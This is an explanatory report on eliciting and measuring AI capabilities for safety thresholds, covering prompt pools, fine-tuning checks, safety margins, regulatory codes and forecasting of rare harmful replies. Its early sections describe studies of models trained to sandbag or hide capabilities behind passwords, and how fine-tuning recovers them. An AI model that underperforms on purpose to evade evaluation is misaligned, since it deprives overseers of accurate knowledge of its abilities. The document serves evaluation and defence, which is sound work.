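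These experiments provide evidence about fine-tuning. They don't show how often prompts miss capabilities in ordinary models, because Greenblatt and colleagues built the models so that normal prompts would fail. They also did not try especially hard to protect the lock against clever prompting. Naturally hidden capabilities may also be harder to recover. In a small artificial task, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it afterwards.

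A model could deliberately underperform on a test, or its developer could have trained it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested prompting more directly than earlier work had. They gave evaluators a mix of models, some of which a separate team had trained to underperform. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden performance, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the test restored it fully in every underperforming model.

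The demonstration had to come from the right test, because training on other tests did not reliably work. This is less encouraging than the 2024 result, in which training on one kind of problem usually helped with others. The single demonstration also raised the scores of some ordinary models, so a jump after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was underperforming on purpose. The cause matters less to an evaluator who only needs to know what the model can do, since the first score was too low either way.

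The underperforming models in that study shared one base model, and their trained underperformance may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in other ways. Researchers are also trying methods that do not depend on prompts or demonstrations. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, recovered some suppressed performance by changing the model's internal computation while it answered.

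### Checking a designed prompt with fine-tuning

A developer can use the same method to check an elicitation prompt. After freezing the prompt, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few correct solutions from the tuning set, then runs that copy on the held-out items with the same prompt. Here is an invented result for the 137 held-out items.

| Correct solutions used for fine-tuning | Case A | Case B |
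|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 63% | 76% |
| 60 | 70% | 77% |

In case B, the score rises 14 points after one solution. A single solution contains too little information to teach most of a difficult subject, so the model could probably already do the work, and the prompt didn't bring out that ability. The developer should treat the 62% as an underestimate and look for what the prompt was missing.

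Case A is harder to interpret. The single solution made no real difference, but 60 solutions added 8 points, and the model may have learned something new from them. To find out, the developer could take a weaker model known to lack the skill and fine-tune it on the same 60 solutions. If its score rises by a similar amount, the solutions are probably teaching the skill or the style of the test.

Whether gains from fine-tuning should count depends on whose effort the test imitates. Someone who has stolen a model, or downloaded a published one, can fine-tune it, so the 70% is relevant to them. For someone who can only send prompts to a company's service, the 70% may overstate what they can get from the model. A fine-tuned score no higher than the prompted one is moderately reassuring, but only if the model was fine-tuned on good solutions to the same kind of task as the test. Poor solutions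 can leave a capability hidden, as they did in the password experiments, and may even lower the score.

### Prompts among the other enhancements

Fine-tuning on a few solutions also can't show what a model could do with a web browser, or as part of a program that splits a task into steps. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure all such improvements on one scale. They reviewed published results for five kinds of post-training enhancement: prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. For each, they estimated the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to improve the model by the same amount.

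Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, and a similar model trained with ten times the computing power scores 60%. If scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase, an enhancement that adds $g$ points to the first model has a compute-equivalent gain of

$$10^{\,g/10}$$

A 7-point improvement is then equivalent to about 5 times the training compute, and a 13-point improvement to about 20 times. On a test where tenfold compute adds only 5 points, a 7-point improvement is equivalent to about 25 times. The multiple therefore depends on both the enhancement and how quickly scores on that test rise with extra training.

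The review found that most of the enhancements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. People often summarise this as a range of 5 to 20 times, but 20 is not an upper limit. The figures also come from enhancements that researchers had thought worth publishing, tested on tasks where they were likely to help.

The range covers much more than prompts, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate what a better prompt would add. It also describes models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since trained many models to reason before answering, which builds one of the most useful prompting methods into the model. A new model's ordinary score may therefore already include part of the gain, as o3-mini's results suggest, and applying the full multiple would count that part twice.

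## Setting the result against a safety threshold

After running a pool of templates, designing an elicitation prompt and checking it with fine-tuning, a developer still has to decide what the results mean for the threshold. A claim that the model cannot reach the threshold is much harder to support than a claim that it can.

### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

To show that a model can score above 60%, the developer needs only one prompt that gets it above that score on held-out items, provided the prompt doesn't give away the answers and the grading is sound. Lower scores with other prompts don't change that conclusion. Whether a 60% score means the model is dangerous in the real world is a separate question, which the developer had to answer when it set the threshold.

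To show that the model cannot score above 60%, the developer has to rule out every prompt a relevant user might write. The median and the 95% quantile can't do this, because some templates in the pool already score higher than both. A failed search rules out only the prompts somebody tried. For example, ordinary prompts would have missed the abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues hid behind passwords.

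A claim of inability therefore rests on several pieces of evidence. Suppose a different model gets 21 of 60 held-out items right (35%) with a designed prompt. Fine-tuning on 60 good solutions raises its score to 38%, and an independent team with the same budget reaches 37%. The remaining 22-point gap to the threshold is more than three times the average gain that Aali and colleagues found for designed prompts. But Sadjoli and colleagues saw one prompt add almost 50 points on a task where the model had been returning empty fields. So the gap is reassuring only if someone has read the failed replies and found real mistakes in them.

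*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists three kinds of argument for accepting a model's risk. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the capability (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). A developer whose model may have crossed the threshold can still release it on a control argument, but then has to test the safeguards.

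### The verdict in the example

Suppose the developer in the running example held out 60 of its 200 items, and the model answers 40 of them correctly with the frozen prompt. The score is 66.7% with a standard error of 6.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 79%. Whether the model passes depends on the rule for comparing this result with the safety threshold.

| Figure compared with the 60% threshold | Value | Verdict |
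|---|---|---|
| Median of the pool | 52% | Below |
| 95% quantile of the pool | 58.6% | Below |
| Best template in the pool | about 62% | Above |
| Designed prompt, score | 66.7% | Above |
| Designed prompt, lower end of the interval | 55% | Ability not firmly shown |
| Designed prompt, upper end of the interval | 79% | Ability not ruled out |

The threshold concerns what a skilled user could get from the model, so the designed prompt is the relevant evidence. Its result suggests that the model exceeds the threshold but doesn't establish it. If the true score with this prompt were exactly 60%, the model would still answer 40 or more items correctly in about 18% of such tests. With little prior information, the probability that the true score exceeds 60% is about 85%. The best template's score of 62% adds some support, though it was the highest of 100 scores and luck probably raised it.

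With 60 items, the whole interval lies above 60% if the model answers at least 43 correctly, and below 60% if it answers at most 28 correctly. A score from 29 to 42 does not settle whether the model passes the threshold with this prompt. Even a score of 28 would show only that the model falls short with this prompt, and somebody might write a better one.

The developer can narrow the interval by adding items, but not by adding templates. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes about 340 held-out items, so the developer has to write 280 new ones. If the model still got two thirds right, the interval would run from 62% to 72% and the claim of ability would be secure. Until then, the developer has fair evidence that the model reaches the threshold and no evidence that it cannot. Since missing a danger usually does more harm than a false alarm, the developer should act as though the model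 has crossed the threshold while it writes the new items.

### What current rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its testing provisions are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Companies that sign the code must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolding it will have in normal use. The code's examples of techniques include prompt engineering, fine-tuning and extra computing time for each answer.

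These provisions don't specify whether a developer should compare the median, the 95% quantile or the best result across prompts with its risk tiers. The closest guidance is the glossary entry on internal validity, the requirement that results be accurate within the test setting. The suggested ways to demonstrate it include large enough samples, statistical power, and repeated runs that vary parts of the test such as "the strength of prompts". A developer could vary prompt strength with a pool of 100 templates or with one weak prompt and one strong one.

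Under the code, each company's report to the EU's AI Office must also describe how the company elicited the model, how it scored the tests, and how scores compare across test settings. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but five samples won't reveal much about the grading. If a grading script misgrades 5% of replies, all five will be graded correctly about 77% of the time.

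Template variance matters most where the code lets a company skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible error. If the earlier model scores 58% under one template and the new one 57%, a different template could easily reverse the order. The code calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, and running both models on the same pool of templates would show how wide that margin needs to be.

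The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported about elicitation by November 2025.

| Model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Prompts revised after an analysis of failures, extended reasoning, five attempts at long virology tasks, tools, scaffolds, versions without refusal training |
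| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Twelve attempts at cyber tasks, tools; also scaffolds, prompting and versions without refusal training, but with no indication of which tests used them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Open-ended and multi-turn prompts, scaffolds, tools, 10 to 50 attempts at cyber tasks, 50 at tests of deception |
| Llama 4, Grok-4, R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max | None |

The only numbers of this kind are counts of attempts at the same task, which measure the effect of retrying rather than of changing the template. No entry mentions a distribution of scores across prompts. The comparison covers models from 2025, so it describes practice at that time and shouldn't be relied on for the newest system cards.

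Companies' own safety frameworks often lack a number to compare a score with. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest total was 34%, for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Outsiders can't check whether a test result crosses such a threshold, whichever statistic the developer reports. The scores measure what companies commit to in these documents, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's testing is weak.

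These documents also change quickly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic released a substantially different version in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and has chapters on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, including their external review. An evaluator should check which version applies before deciding what a score has to show.

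### Safety margins and who should set them

A safety margin is how far below the threshold the developer starts to act. The European Commission's code requires a margin that allows for under-elicitation in the tests, improvements in capability after the tests, and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around. The code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk. METR (2025) has published framework text that corresponds to the code and also calls for "appropriate safety margins".

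The developer in the example could set its margin to cover both sampling error and under-elicitation. Sampling error is about 12 points with 60 held-out items. Suppose fine-tuning on 60 solutions added 8 points to the designed prompt's score, and the developer uses this as a rough estimate of under-elicitation. Under-elicitation always lowers the score, so it won't cancel against sampling error, and the cautious choice is to add the two. The developer would then act on any held-out score above 60 − 12 − 8, or 40%.

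That margin is wide enough that many harmless models would reach the trigger. With 340 held-out items, the sampling part of the margin would shrink to 5 points and the trigger would rise to 47%. Writing more items costs money, but it lets the developer release more models without precautions they don't need.

The margin also depends on which statistic the developer reports. If the developer reported only the pool's median, the margin would also have to cover the gap between an ordinary template and a designed prompt, which is nearly 15 points here. A developer that hasn't designed a prompt doesn't know how large that gap is. A margin borrowed from another test would be a guess, because the gain from a designed prompt varies so much between models and tasks.

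Under the code, each company sets its own margin and must explain it to the AI Office. Companies gain from a narrow margin, and most have few internal checks on how they set it. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may discourage developers from including a precise margin.

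The evaluators know the sampling error and can estimate what the prompt missed, so they should supply both figures. A regulator, or at least a board that doesn't depend on the launch, should decide before anyone sees a score how often to accept a wrong verdict, because that is a judgement about who bears the harm. The regulator should probably fix the method for calculating the margin rather than one margin for all tests, which would be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

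External reviewers could check the result, as long as the developer isn't the only one choosing them. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, approves the reviewers of its Risk Reports.

### Whether strong elicitation overstates the risk

One objection is that a prompt which took a skilled team a week to write shows little about what real users will do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a search over prompts can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. A correct answer on a test is also only one step towards harm, since somebody still has to obtain materials or break into a network. A developer that restricts a model on such evidence may deprive many people of a useful product to prevent something that would never have happened.

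A prompt's rarity matters if users arrive at prompts by chance. But attackers choose their prompts, keep the ones that work and share them, so a prompt that one person in a million would think of can be on a public forum the next day.

The objection is a good reason to match the elicitation effort to the threat. The code's definition of elicitation covers the capabilities that "can likely be attained", and it ties the effort to the actors in each scenario. If a threshold concerns novices, a prompt that only an expert could write shouldn't count towards it. The reasoning that set the threshold at 60% should account for the other obstacles to causing harm, and a developer that also lowers the test score for them counts them twice.

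Strong elicitation can also miss a behaviour. Jones and colleagues add that this can happen because an optimiser searches the wrong kind of prompt or settles on one that is better than similar prompts but not the best overall.

The objection holds for a different kind of threshold, one that limits how often something happens. A designed prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice proves that this can happen, but doesn't show whether it will happen in one conversation in a thousand or one in a billion.

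### Thresholds on how often harm occurs

Suppose a developer promises fewer than one harmful reply per million queries. To test this, it needs queries like those that users will send, in the proportions in which they will send them. If $p$ is the probability of a harmful reply to a random query and $Q$ is the number of queries, the expected number of harmful replies is

$$Q \times p$$

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this formula to two small open models. Each model answered 90 risky prompts from a safety benchmark, 100 times per prompt. The table gives the expected failures per 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure.

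| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also replies that should have been refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma fails between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined, so a threshold on the failure rate has to define failure exactly. The mix of queries matters even more, because these counts of harmful replies per 100,000 queries would be right only if every user sent prompts like the benchmark's. If only one real query in 1,000 is like that, and each model answers the rest safely, the counts fall to about 5 for Gemma and 1 for GPT-OSS.

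Direct testing can't confirm a very low rate of harmful replies without a very large number of queries. If the developer runs 1,000 realistic queries and sees no harmful reply, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful replies per million. A model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million queries without a failure.

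### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating its *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that a random reply to it will show the behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a probability of one in 10,000. If the highest probabilities in a small test follow a regular pattern, a developer can extrapolate it to a much larger number of queries.

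The researchers convert each probability into a score, which rises as $p$ rises:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line at the top end:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

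with $a$ negative. This is the pattern in the tail of a Gumbel distribution, so the researchers call their procedure the *Gumbel-tail method*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$, which gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} p$ has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

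| Queries | Probability that about one query exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

No query in the test comes close to producing the behaviour reliably, but the forecast is that someone among a million users will find a query that produces it about once in 15 tries. Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

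To test the Gumbel-tail method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low create false confidence, and the Gumbel-tail method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

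Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate but far smaller than the probability of getting any useful answer. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

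In another of their experiments, which is close to a template pool, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model for its product) covering different jobs and personalities. The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They used a small test to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer under any system prompt, and their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one. A developer whose customers write their own system prompts could use this method to estimate the worst case among those prompts.

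Every forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distribution changes, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular service may receive billions. The forecast line is also fitted to ten points and has no error bar.

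For the same reason, the method can't supply the bound that a claim of inability still needs. It predicts the best score from many more draws from the same source. Applied to the developer's 100 templates, it might predict the best score among 1,000 similar ones, but not the score of a prompt that someone designs after reading the model's mistakes.

### Estimating very small probabilities

The Gumbel-tail method needs each query's elicitation probability, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by making harmful replies more common and then correcting for it. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less, sample $k$ replies from the altered model, and compute

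$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i \, \frac{P_{\text{original}}(\text{reply } i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(\text{reply } i)}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if a judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it but most outside evaluators cannot.

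The researchers also measured how much testers miss by checking only one reply per request. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely reply, but it complied with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

Wording affects these small probabilities far more than it affects most test scores. The researchers asked Grok-3 to reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning or adding tricks to get past a model's safeguards. Grok-3 refused four of the requests, which left 309. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The 19% figure is the highest of 25 estimates. Plain sampling supported the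 high estimates, but 10,000 samples couldn't confirm a figure as low as one in a million. A developer that tests each request in one wording could therefore misjudge its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a test of rates needs many wordings too.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If a share $F$ of queries have a probability below some level, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is

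$$1 - F^{\,n}$$

With $F$ at 99.9% and 1,000 new queries, that is 63%. The forecasts were close to the actual results. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up on both sides of the split. That makes forecasting easier than it would be for new subjects. They also tested only small models that don't reason before answering, in single-message exchanges.

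### A reporting template

A report that covers both ordinary and skilled users includes the pool's scores and the designed prompt's, and is about a page long. The table shows such a report for the running example, with invented details where the example had none.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | Someone who prompts well, with a week and an undergraduate's knowledge, can get 60% or more |
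| Rule, fixed before testing | Act if the designed prompt scores above 40% on held-out items |
| Margin | 20 points: 12 for sampling error, 8 for under-elicitation; approved by the board's risk committee |
| Template pool | 100 templates from six writers; four discarded for changing the task |
| Grading | Same rule for every template; evaluators read all unparsed replies and 50 of those marked wrong |
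| Scores over the pool, 200 items | 5% quantile 45.4%, median 52%, 95% quantile 58.6%, best 62%, standard deviation 4 points |
| Search for a designed prompt | Seven versions on 137 tuning items; stopped under a rule written in advance |
| Test's own template on held-out items | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Designed prompt on held-out items | 40 of 60 (66.7%, 95% interval 55% to 79%) |
| Checks for missed ability | Fine-tuning on one solution added 1 point, on 60 solutions 8 points; no second team has tried |
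| Conclusion | The model probably reaches the threshold; stronger safeguards apply |
| Not supported | Any claim that 79% is the most a user could get |

The developer should also report what share of the templates in the pool the designed prompt beats on the same 60 items. This takes no further runs because the developer already has every template's answers to those items, but nobody should look at those answers until the prompt is final.

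For a threshold on a rate, the report should state where the queries came from and when, how many there were, how many wordings and replies each one got, and what counted as a failure. These entries replace the ones about the designed prompt. If the report includes a forecast, it should also state how many times larger the forecast's scale is than the test's, and the developer should compare the forecast with real use after release.

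The public version can leave out the designed prompt, since on a test of a hazardous skill the prompt is itself instructions for getting dangerous help. The regulator and the external reviewers need the full prompt to repeat the result or try to beat it.
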